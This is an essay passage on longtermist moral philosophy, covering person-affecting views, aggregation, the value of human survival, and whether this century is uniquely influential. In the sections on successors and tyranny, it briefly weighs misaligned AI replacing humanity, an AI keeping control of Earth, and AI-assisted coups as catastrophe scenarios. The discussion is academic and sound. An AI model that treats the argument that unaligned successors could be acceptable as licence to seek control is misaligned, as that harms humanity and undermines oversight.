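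Wilkinson first considers a case without risk. In the table, Pat is alive now and the others will live in the future. A critic would typically deny that Great Future is better than Great Present, however many people the future contains.

| Outcome | Pat | Quinn | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present | great life | okay life | okay life | – | – |
| Great Future | okay life | – | – | great life | great life |
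| Rearranged | great life | great life | okay life | – | – |

Great Future and Rearranged each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good if it makes no difference who has which life. Wilkinson calls this principle Anonymity. Rearranged is better than Great Present because it contains the same people, with Quinn better off and nobody worse off. Great Future is therefore better than Great Present. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to reject Anonymity, deny that making someone better off without making anyone worse off is an improvement, or deny that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

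Someone who cares about particular people rather than patterns of welfare may be willing to give up Anonymity. Wilkinson therefore replaces it with the weaker principle that we can always compare two outcomes containing the same number of people. Wilkinson then arranges three outcomes in a circle, where each outcome shares only one person with the next, and that person is better off in the earlier outcome. By the critic's reasoning, each outcome is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as the first, so all three must be equally good. But improving one person's life in one of them should make it better than the other two, and the critic's reasoning still implies that it isn't.

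A narrow person-affecting view can avoid the claims of future people by saying that we cannot compare outcomes that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes such views implausible, since almost every large decision changes who will live. I think it would also leave us unable to call even a ruined future worse if different people would live in it.

Adding risk does not help the critic much. Suppose we start with a certainty of great future lives, then repeatedly give up a little probability in exchange for a vastly better outcome. If each trade is an improvement, we eventually reach a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future that is better than the original certainty. Wilkinson shows that a critic can stop this process only by refusing, at some point, an arbitrarily large gain to avoid an arbitrarily small increase in risk.

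The same conclusion follows from considering the gamble from each future person's point of view. Suppose the gap between a fantastic life and a great one is more than 999 times the gap between a great life and an okay one. Then a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic life, with an okay life otherwise, gives each person higher expected welfare than a guaranteed great life. If the same people will exist either way, the gamble is better in expectation for each future person and no worse for anyone alive now.

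Wilkinson's last result also derives In-Principle Longtermism, this time from Anonymity, two weak principles about welfare and probability, and the principle that events our choices cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, should not change which choice is better. It does not start from the comparison between Great Present and Great Future.

Wilkinson extends the results to cases where the better future also has more people by adding the principle that one extra person with an excellent life does not stop an otherwise better outcome from being better. This supports efforts to make the future both larger and better. It does not show that a populated future is better than an empty one, because both futures being compared contain people. The results also allow future lives to be as numerous and as good as we like. A critic can therefore accept In-Principle Longtermism but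 reject longtermism on the grounds that nobody has opportunities that good, and Wilkinson thinks the debate should turn to whether anyone does.

### From what is best to what we must do

Greaves and MacAskill move from claims about value to claims about duty by arguing that high stakes can oblige us to choose a near-best option if doing so neither breaks a serious prohibition nor requires a serious sacrifice. Mogensen discusses an earlier and bolder version, which he calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, prohibitions and personal interests tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake, so one ought simply to do what is best.

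The philosopher Charlotte Unruh objects even to the modest version. Unruh holds that we must help others often enough but may choose how, even when a better option would require little sacrifice. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies with the case of a person drowning while your finger rests on a button that would send a nearby robot lifeguard. Refusing to press it because your chosen cause is music would be indecent. If another button supported the arts and only one of the two could work, some people might let you choose the arts over saving one life, but not over preventing a genocide.

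But the drowning person already exists and will be worse off without help. Mogensen's main objection concerns people who will not be worse off. In one example, Hiroko can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes for the sake of the example that blindness lowers welfare, and agrees that waiting would be better. But it is permissible for Hiroko to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. Anyone who says she must have the sighted child rather than the blind one needs to explain why, and Mogensen finds no satisfactory explanation.

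Mogensen then argues that even a huge loss of value need not make an act wrong when the people who would have enjoyed that value are different from those who will exist instead. If Hiroko may conceive now once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the choice, and with enough repetitions the total loss can be as large as we like. The step from once to every time is open to doubt, because permission to do each of several things is not always permission to do all of them. I may decline any particular request for a donation, but it does not follow that I may decline every request for the rest of my life.

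The objection is also compatible with much of the case for helping future people. Mogensen grants that improving future lives is better and that we have moral reason to do it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues that good people look beyond their minimum duties, and a donor who wants to do the most good can ignore whether failing to do so would be wrong. We would also still have a duty not to create miserable lives.

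### When small chances meet large claims

Some philosophers grant future people full moral claims and still deny that we must put them first. They object to aggregation, which means adding up many people's small claims to outweigh one person's large claim. In an example by T. M. Scanlon, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers would miss the game.

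Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies this to catastrophic risk. A donor can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient stands to lose their life, while the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. If we compare claims one at a time, each patient's claim is stronger than any citizen's, so the donor should fund the treatment. This would be true even if the country were a thousand times larger.

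Many opponents of full aggregation let claims add up if they are similar in strength, so that ten people facing paralysis can outweigh one facing death. Curran argues that even on this view, claims to avoid tiny risks are too weak to count. You should cross a road to save a choking child despite a very small chance that a car will kill you. This suggests that your claim to avoid that risk cannot compete with the child's claim to be saved.

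It also doesn't help to consider the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If the citizens faced separate risks, we could expect about 50 more of them to die without the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none, so the donor who funds the research will almost certainly save nobody.

This reasoning could also rule out ordinary spending on public safety. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people. A government surely ought to protect the city, even if the money could instead save one patient who will otherwise die. Curran replies that a long programme against floods, earthquakes and volcanoes will almost certainly save people, which gives the government a justification to offer the patient. Most attempts to shape the far future change the probabilities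 so little that no practicable number of them would make saving someone almost certain. Curran admits that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives is still hard to justify on the strictest version of the theory, which seems to me a serious weakness.

Mogensen finds this objection less convincing. A view that always prefers a sure rescue to small chances would save one dying person rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, accepts that identified people cannot have absolute priority. Heikkinen compares giving $1 million to about a thousand poor households with giving it to AI research, and favours the households unless the research has overwhelmingly more expected value. But many strong longtermists say it does. The moderate form of the objection therefore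 has much more force against someone who thinks risk reduction is ten times better than the best near-term charity than against someone who thinks it is a billion times better.

### How the answers change the ranking

A person-affecting view makes extinction count as less bad, but its effect on AI's priority depends on what an AI catastrophe would be like. In the invented comparison, pandemic work comes first if future lives have no weight. A donor with a wide view, however, would count it as a loss if an AI catastrophe left a trillion future people with lives of no value to them when a trillion people could have had good lives. If the pandemic's only long-term harm is that future people never exist, AI work comes first once about 0.5% of AI catastrophes are of this kind. If that long-term harm is entirely that survivors' descendants have worse lives, the proportion has to reach about 9%.

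The asymmetry, which gives no weight to missing happy lives but full weight to miserable ones, shifts priorities further in the same direction. On this view, a future full of suffering is much worse than an empty one, so preventing a cruel and permanent AI dictatorship should matter more than preventing a pandemic that kills everyone, at least for the sake of future people. Both catastrophes would still threaten the 8 billion people alive now, and some people value humanity's survival for reasons other than welfare, such as the continuation of its culture.

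A donor with a narrow view doesn't have this extra reason to work on AI, because the people living under the dictatorship would not have existed otherwise. Unless those people's lives were worse than no life at all, the donor would have to rank the risks by how they affect people alive today and anyone else who will exist whichever work gets the money. In the invented example, that puts pandemics first.

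## How valuable is humanity's survival, compared with how well the future goes?

In the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes, but thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

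The larger war adds only 80 million deaths, so Parfit's answer must depend on the future that extinction would prevent. He points out that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still be to come.

Parfit thought that two groups with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction would prevent. Other people think the sum of happiness matters little and care instead about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the loss of later centuries' achievements, which Parfit expected to be the greatest. A person can therefore accept the survival claim without accepting the total view. But both groups must assume that the survivors of the smaller war would recover.

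### How people judge the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll of the smaller one to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers describe those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

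They randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question, and 196 Oxford students to two. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| They kill zebras instead | 44% | 35% | – |
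| They make people sterile instead | 47% | 29% | – |
| They kill people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| They kill people, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. More participants found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterilisation versions, which make the immediate harm to people less vivid, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate sample of people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

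The plain version doesn't mention recovery, so its answers are weaker evidence against Parfit than they seem. Someone who expects the loss of 80% of humanity to ruin civilisation permanently could share Parfit's values and still choose the first difference. The reminder makes it explicit that survivors could recover, but it may also steer participants' answers by directing their attention. The percentages also exclude anyone who gave a different ranking, including a third of the students who saw the plain version.

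The British results broadly held up in the American and student samples. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked a simpler question that did not involve near-extinction. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

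Although people called extinction bad, they did not make preventing it their top priority. Americans ranked it sixth out of eight social issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but they thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's top priority. In one experiment, before asking about extinction, Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely the death of a whole city would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how participants prioritised extinction against other issues.

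### Reasons to value survival that do not depend on happy lives

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes three positions on extinction. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, extinction is bad partly because of what the world lacks afterwards. On an equivalence view, it is only as bad as the way it happens, including the deaths and the fear. On a pro-extinctionist view, a world without humanity would be better.

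The philosopher Johann Frick defends a further-loss view in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a natural wonder or a great work of art. The proper response to such things is to preserve them, not necessarily to make more of them. Someone who loves the Great Barrier Reef wants it to last but need not want ten more reefs. Similarly, we can have a strong reason to prevent extinction without having any reason to enlarge the population.

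On Frick's view, the loss from extinction does not grow with the number of future lives, so the donor's formula needs a fixed additional loss, V, for the end of humanity. In the invented comparison of AI and pandemic work, suppose the donor gives future welfare no weight and humanity survives the pandemic. AI work then comes first if V is worth more than about 5.3 billion lives. A donor who thinks the end of humanity adds a loss as great as the deaths of everyone alive now would therefore fund AI work. However, the number of lives V is worth cannot be worked out from the comparison with reefs and paintings.

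In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from what people already care about. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people's continued existence after we die. In one thought experiment, described in *After the Meteor Strike* (London Review of Books), you know that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after your own natural death. In another, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity becomes infertile. Infertility need not shorten anyone's life, but Scheffler predicts that we would be deeply dismayed and that many of our projects would stop seeming worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little point in work that will take fifty years to produce a treatment.

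In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one specific sense, which is that the prospect of humanity's imminent end would do more to undermine our ability to value other things than the prospect of our own death. Hiller argues that this reasoning is fallacious. One doubtful step is the inference that something matters more to us because our ability to value other things depends on it. We cannot value anything without oxygen, but it does not follow that oxygen matters more to us than our children do.

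This objection does not refute Scheffler's weaker point that we have reasons of our own to want successors. Greaves's review of Scheffler's later work lists these as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. They include a researcher's interest in having someone finish the work and our wish for the things we value to last. *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (Scheffler 2025) adds that such reasons can strengthen our moral motivation to deal with climate change and nuclear proliferation.

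But the cancer researcher needs successors for perhaps a century, not a billion years. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial in this way, and that they will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Scheffler's reasons for preventing extinction are also reasons to prevent a war that leaves 80 million survivors but ends most of the world's languages, universities and religious communities. A donor moved by these reasons has less cause than Parfit to think extinction far worse than a very large nuclear war.

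In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to ask whom extinction would wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. She argues that people who never exist cannot reject anything, and that no person has a complaint about the loss of the species or of civilisation in itself. The remaining complaints are about the early or painful deaths of existing people and the psychological harm they would suffer, which could include the despair Scheffler describes. If everyone freely chose not to have children, extinction might wrong nobody. Her claim is about wrongness, so someone could accept it and still think a painless, voluntary extinction would be an immense loss.

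### Could survival be neutral or bad?

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), argue that the future could contain far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. If our descendants settle space, they might run vast numbers of conscious computer programs without caring how those programs feel. Such suffering would not require cruelty, because people can contribute to suffering without wanting it, as most people who eat factory-farmed meat do.

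Whether this possibility makes survival bad in expectation depends on how likely and how bad such a future is. Suppose that survival has a 99% chance of leading to a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of leading to a future dominated by suffering, worth −k. Survival is then worth having if k is below 99. Someone who thinks that happiness and suffering of equal intensity cancel out would probably accept such a k, but someone who thinks that no ordinary amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Althaus and Gloor recommend making the worst futures less likely, not hastening extinction.

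David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues, without predicting a terrible future, that it would be better if humanity died out by having no more children. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss out on it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage. Benatar does not advocate killing people, because he thinks death harms those who already exist.

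Benatar's argument implies that coming into existence harms a person whose life is blissful except for one pinprick, which most people find very hard to believe. Critics can also explain our reluctance to create miserable children without his asymmetry, for example with the view Mogensen sets out.

Rex Lee accepts a kind of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, but uses it to support longtermism. *Future People as Future Victims* (2025) builds on Seana Shiffrin's argument that parents expose children to serious harms without their consent. Harming someone without consent can be permissible if it prevents a greater harm or brings a benefit so large that the harm is trivial by comparison. Lee denies that creating an ordinary life meets either condition. Lee concludes that future people are victims of procreation and that we owe them compensation, especially since we benefit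 when they keep the economy running and continue our projects. Lee thinks we owe more to nearer generations because we are more responsible for their suffering and gain more from their existence.

On Lee's view, this wrong could end through either extinction or a utopia in which nobody suffers. Lee wants longtermists to aim for the utopia, and holds that helping the people who will exist always takes priority over ensuring that people exist at all. A critic will probably attack the claim that ordinary benefits are too small. Many people with chronic pain or serious losses are very glad to be alive, though Lee could answer that being glad afterwards is not the same as having consented.

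MacAskill offers a more general reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022): people often pursue good things because they are good, but seldom pursue bad things because they are bad. This is only partly reassuring, because factory farming causes enormous suffering as a side effect. Survival also keeps options open. If life turned out to be a mistake, our descendants could stop having children, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, which is compatible with having good reasons to preserve it now. But the option to end it later is worth little if the people in power don't care about those who suffer.

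### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for improving the future, not only securing it, in *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. They multiply the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future that people could realistically achieve is 1.

In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of the best possible value. If the best possible future is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing all extinction risk would add only 0.02, because the extra 20% chance of survival would bring a future worth 0.1. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, so falling short is 36 times as large a problem as extinction. Solving both problems would add 0.92, which is 0.18 more than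 the sum of the separate gains, because the extra 20% chance of survival would then bring a future worth 1 instead of 0.1.

The table shows how the comparison changes with other inputs.

| Chance of survival | Value achieved after survival | Cost of extinction | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

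Falling short loses more value than extinction whenever the percentage in the second column is lower than the chance of survival in the first. Few people put the chance of survival as low as 10%, so most of the dispute is about whether the 10% in the second column is right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend low figures by arguing that a single moral mistake could waste most of the future's value. A free and prosperous society might mistreat conscious AI systems, for example, or use the resources of distant galaxies for something almost worthless. If the value of a future is the product of five factors and each reaches 63% of its best level, the future achieves only about 10% of its best possible value. They also doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral views and act on them. They see more hope in bargaining between people with different values, provided that threats and concentrated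 power don't undermine it.

Many people will reject what the 10% figure implies. On this scale, a future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Suppose a world without poverty, war or serious disease would last for a billion years. Anyone who would refuse to exchange it for an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, must either value it at more than 0.11 or reject expected value as a guide to such gambles. Someone who values it at 0.95 and expects humanity to achieve it will worry more about extinction.

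People disagree partly over whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill described a newer theory, the saturation view, on which additional lives of the same type add less and less value. On this view, the best future contains a great variety of lives, and total value has an upper limit. The theory avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. It could also change the 10% in either direction, because a varied civilisation might come close to the limit without using every galaxy well, while a uniform one might fall far short even if everyone in it were happy.

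The saturation view also limits how much additional suffering of the same type can matter, even if it affects vast numbers of beings. MacAskill regards this as the theory's main drawback, and anyone who shares Althaus and Gloor's concerns will find it hard to accept.

Even if the 10% is right, the ratio of 36 to 1 compares the sizes of two problems, not the value of spending money on them. Suppose $100 million removes 1% of the extinction risk in the illustration, which adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. Spending the same amount on flourishing would match that if it closed one thirty-sixth of 1% of the gap between a typical future and the best one. Nobody has a tested way to close even that much of it. MacAskill's suggestions to Wiblin include shaping the character of AI systems, which already advise millions of people. He also wants humanity to aim for "viatopia", a state from which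 society can steer itself towards something very good, because past visions of utopia have so often looked terrible later.

The model also assumes that the worlds we save from extinction are as good as other surviving worlds. This is reasonable for asteroids, which strike good and bad societies alike, but less clearly so for engineered pandemics or nuclear war, because a civilisation that barely avoids destroying itself may have worse institutions than one that was never close to disaster. If so, preventing extinction is worth less than the model implies.

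### When something else carries on

Human extinction would not destroy all of the future's value if other beings went on to create something good. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks both whether an AI system that does not share our goals deserves moral concern and whether it would be a good successor, one we should be glad to see running the future. A conscious AI might deserve our concern because it can suffer, but be a bad successor because it wants only to cover the galaxy with lifeless machinery. Christiano thinks some unaligned systems might still be good successors.

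The researcher Matthew Barnett has since argued that utilitarians should not assume that a future under unaligned AI would be much worse than one under humans. His reasons are that such AI systems might well be conscious, and that most humans don't try to maximise welfare either. Whether he is right depends partly on where the value of a human future would come from. If it would come mainly from people reflecting on what is good and then pursuing it, a future under AI systems with arbitrary goals would probably lack most of that value. But such systems might produce as much value as humans if it would mostly be a by-product of conscious beings living their lives.

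In the invented comparison, once future lives dominate the calculation, AI work keeps its lead over pandemic work unless AI successors would preserve at least about 92% of the future's value on average. That percentage is relative to the future humans would otherwise have, not the best possible one. If humans would achieve only 10% of the best possible value, successors would need to achieve only about 9.2% to reach the threshold. Someone who is pessimistic about human flourishing therefore has less reason to fear replacement by AI, unless they are also pessimistic about the AI systems.

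Frick's view makes it harder to count AI systems as a continuation of what we value, because a galaxy full of happy strangers would not preserve humanity. Whether AI systems could preserve it depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that discusses Frick, suggests that people tend to think of humanity as something like a corporate body, not just as all the humans alive. A university, for example, can outlive all its founding members. Perhaps humanity could likewise continue through AI systems that inherited our languages and institutions, but this would be much less plausible if they had killed us to get them.

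Another species might also develop a civilisation. If a pandemic killed only humans, other animals would have up to a billion years to do so. If they had a 40% chance of creating a future as good as ours, L for that pandemic would be 0.6, not 1. Nobody knows the real chance, and we can infer little about it from civilisation having arisen once on Earth. An AI system that kept control of the planet could prevent another species from developing a civilisation. Civilisations elsewhere in the universe could also reduce the loss if they eventually settled the regions we would have reached. But an expanding AI might compete with them or harm them, which would make an AI catastrophe worse than a pandemic that killed everyone.

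### Extinction, tyranny and replacement

These views differ most over catastrophes that leave someone alive. The table shows how each view ranks three such catastrophes against an extinction that leaves no successors.

| View | Permanent tyranny | Nuclear war with survivors | Replacement by flourishing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, with a good future expected | Less bad if lives under it are worth living | Much less bad if survivors recover | Much less bad |
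| Frick's final value | Less bad, since humanity continues | Much less bad | About as bad, unless the AI systems count as humanity |
| Scheffler's attachments | Less bad if our projects can continue | Closer to extinction if it destroys traditions | Depends on whether they continue our projects |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Can be worse, since future people would have complaints | Nearly as bad if nearly everyone dies | About as bad if they kill us |
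| Suffering-focused views | Worse if it causes great suffering | Depends on the survivors' lives | Depends on whether they cause suffering |

L can be greater than 1 for a permanent tyranny. Suppose the future would otherwise be worth 0.1 on the scale from *Better Futures*. A tyranny worth 0.02 would destroy 80% of that value, so it would be less bad than extinction. One worth −0.1 would lose twice as much value as extinction. A donor who thinks the second kind of tyranny is a serious possibility should give more priority to work against AI-assisted coups, and less to refuges that would help a few people survive a pandemic.

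People who fear the same AI systems can also disagree about how widely to distribute power, depending on whether they prioritise survival or the quality of the future. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk want very few actors in control, because anyone with a bioweapon or a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill prefers to distribute power widely, because any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and the people who win absolute power are often unusually cruel. He would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than a single country, since one democracy might become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together.

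## Is this century more influential than later ones?

Parfit thought that extinction would be an immense loss and that people living around now have an unusual chance to prevent it. In *Reasons and Persons* he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011) he called our time "the hinge of history", a phrase that gave the debate its name. His reasons were that the world had never changed so fast, and that if humanity got through its most dangerous period, our descendants could spread through the galaxy.

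Parfit did little to defend the claim. In a 2015 talk he gave one argument, that the danger is greatest before we settle other planets, because settling them would protect humanity from disasters such as a large asteroid. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill examined the claim in detail and concluded that it is probably false. The paper, which became a chapter in a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy, grew out of MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* In the post, he guessed that many longtermists he knew would give the claim a probability above 30%, and put his own figure between 0.1% and 1%.

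People usually believe the claim for one of two reasons. Some accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Others expect a lock-in, most often because they think superintelligent AI will let whoever controls it, or the AI itself, determine the rest of history. Neither belief is quite enough to establish the claim. If the risk is high but nobody can reduce it, or if it will be even higher in 2300, people alive today are not in the best position to help.

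### Giving now or giving later

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then, instead of investing it. He chose this definition because it bears on whether donors should spend now or invest and spend later. Money invested at a real 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Leaving aside diminishing returns and the risk of losing the money, a donor should therefore spend now only if a dollar does at least about 17,000 times as much good today as it would in 200 years.

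The threshold is much lower if influence depends on a donor's share of the world's wealth, as it might when rival groups compete for political power. MacAskill calculates that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, that share rises only sevenfold in 200 years. A donor who thinks today's opportunities are 100 times better than those of 2226 should therefore spend now if influence depends on share of wealth, but save if it depends on the absolute amount.

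Influentialness also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential in this sense. If you have a 60% chance of choosing the right project, a trustee in the next century will have an 80% chance, and the right project is worth the same in both cases, then passing the money on is the better choice.

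Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, whereas MacAskill asks about people alive today. The difference matters to donors because, if the hinge of history is 200 years away, they have a reason to save money for it.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's main argument begins with how confident we should be before looking at any evidence. He uses the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should initially reason as if you were a random member of the population. For example, before you learn anything about your own sense of humour, the chance that you are among the 100 funniest of Scotland's 5.4 million people is 100 in 5.4 million.

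If our descendants settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could be yet to live. The prior probability that you are among the million most influential people would then be 1 in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only 100 trillion people are yet to live, the probability is 1 in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure its strength with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. The case for a time of perils or an imminent lock-in consists of informal arguments about events that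 haven't happened yet, and MacAskill doubts that they should count for millions of times more than a good trial.

He also finds the claim "fishy". If the cards in a supposedly shuffled pack come out in perfect order, you should suspect that the pack wasn't really shuffled. Likewise, if you conclude that you live at the most important moment in history, a mistake in your reasoning is more likely than the coincidence. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. Over 2,000 years ago the Chinese statesman Li Si called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his king to unify the country.

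One reply is that we need only live at an enormously influential time, not the most influential one. MacAskill answers that if some later time is more influential, a donor should try to save money for it. Another reply is that nobody can pass money on for a million years, so only the next thousand or so matter. He accepts that this makes it much more plausible that our time is the most influential, but still thinks it unlikely that the best moment in a thousand years is now.

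### How unusual is the present?

MacAskill considers two features of our time that could justify moving far from the prior. The first is that we live early, in a small civilisation on a single planet. One disaster could therefore reach everyone, and each person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in an interstellar civilisation. Anyone can also communicate with almost anyone else immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years.

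He thinks this should raise our confidence considerably, but not enough. Settling a second planet would protect us from asteroids, which are a tiny risk, but would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence. Humanity may also remain in the solar system for tens of thousands of years, in which case people in the year 5000 will share most of our advantages.

The other feature is rapid growth, which he considers the stronger argument. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast has to be a brief phase. During that phase, people invent things quickly and are more likely to come across the technology that decides humanity's future. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should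 therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within roughly these 10,000 years.

But this does not distinguish this century from the next few. Fast change can also make people less influential, because a plan that takes 80 years to produce results works best if the world is still recognisable by then.

### Which prior is right?

Mogensen replied to MacAskill in the journal *Analysis*. In MacAskill's version of the claim, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. If we knew that to be true, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is now in doubt. Mogensen therefore suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which allows for a substantial chance of extinction soon.

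This changes the prior. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over its possible values, which gives E(1/N), where E stands for expected value. It is tempting to use 1/E(N) instead, but the two can be vastly different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last (N = 7,700) and a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people (N = 10<sup>18</sup>):

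- 1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>), or about one in a million trillion
- E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000

The correct figure, E(1/N), is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of an early end, so making the long future longer would hardly change it.

A prior of 1 in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But much of the remaining gap is about who you are rather than when you live. At most 1 in 7,700 people alive today can be among the million most influential, and a donor with $100 million and an interest in existential risk could easily be one of them. If we ask about generations instead of individuals, a 10% chance that ours is the last makes the prior at least 10%, because the last generation is automatically the most influential of those that remain.

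MacAskill answers this in a note added to his 2019 post, where he says he wants to assess the combined claim that ours is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who believe in the time of perils think this combination is likely if we act wisely. Mogensen's calculation does not make the combination any more probable, because the 1 in 77,000 comes almost entirely from cases in which humanity ends. But a donor deciding whether to save should still count those cases, since savings are worthless if nobody is left to spend them.

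In the comments on MacAskill's post, Ord objected to the uniform prior itself. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once, and happening early rules out happening later, so earlier centuries should get more weight. Ord suggested Laplace's rule of succession, on which an event that has not occurred in n periods has a 1 in n + 2 chance of occurring in the next. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. If we count lives instead of years, the chance is about 5%, because roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. A variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

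MacAskill replied that the same rule would make the first human being 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even with billions still to come. The rule's result also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals or from the industrial revolution. Ord agreed that the rule does not suit properties like strength, but said that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. This is a serious problem for the base-rate argument, because nobody can rule out a deadly engineered plague by pointing out how many people would live if it never happened. Ord's 5% is fragile too, but anyone who gives his kind of prior even modest weight cannot dismiss the claim before looking at the evidence.

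### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on the prior. He compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew from straw. This person knew nothing about asteroid impacts, could not have prevented one, and probably regarded slavery as natural. We would rather they had left their money to us than tried to improve the far future themselves.

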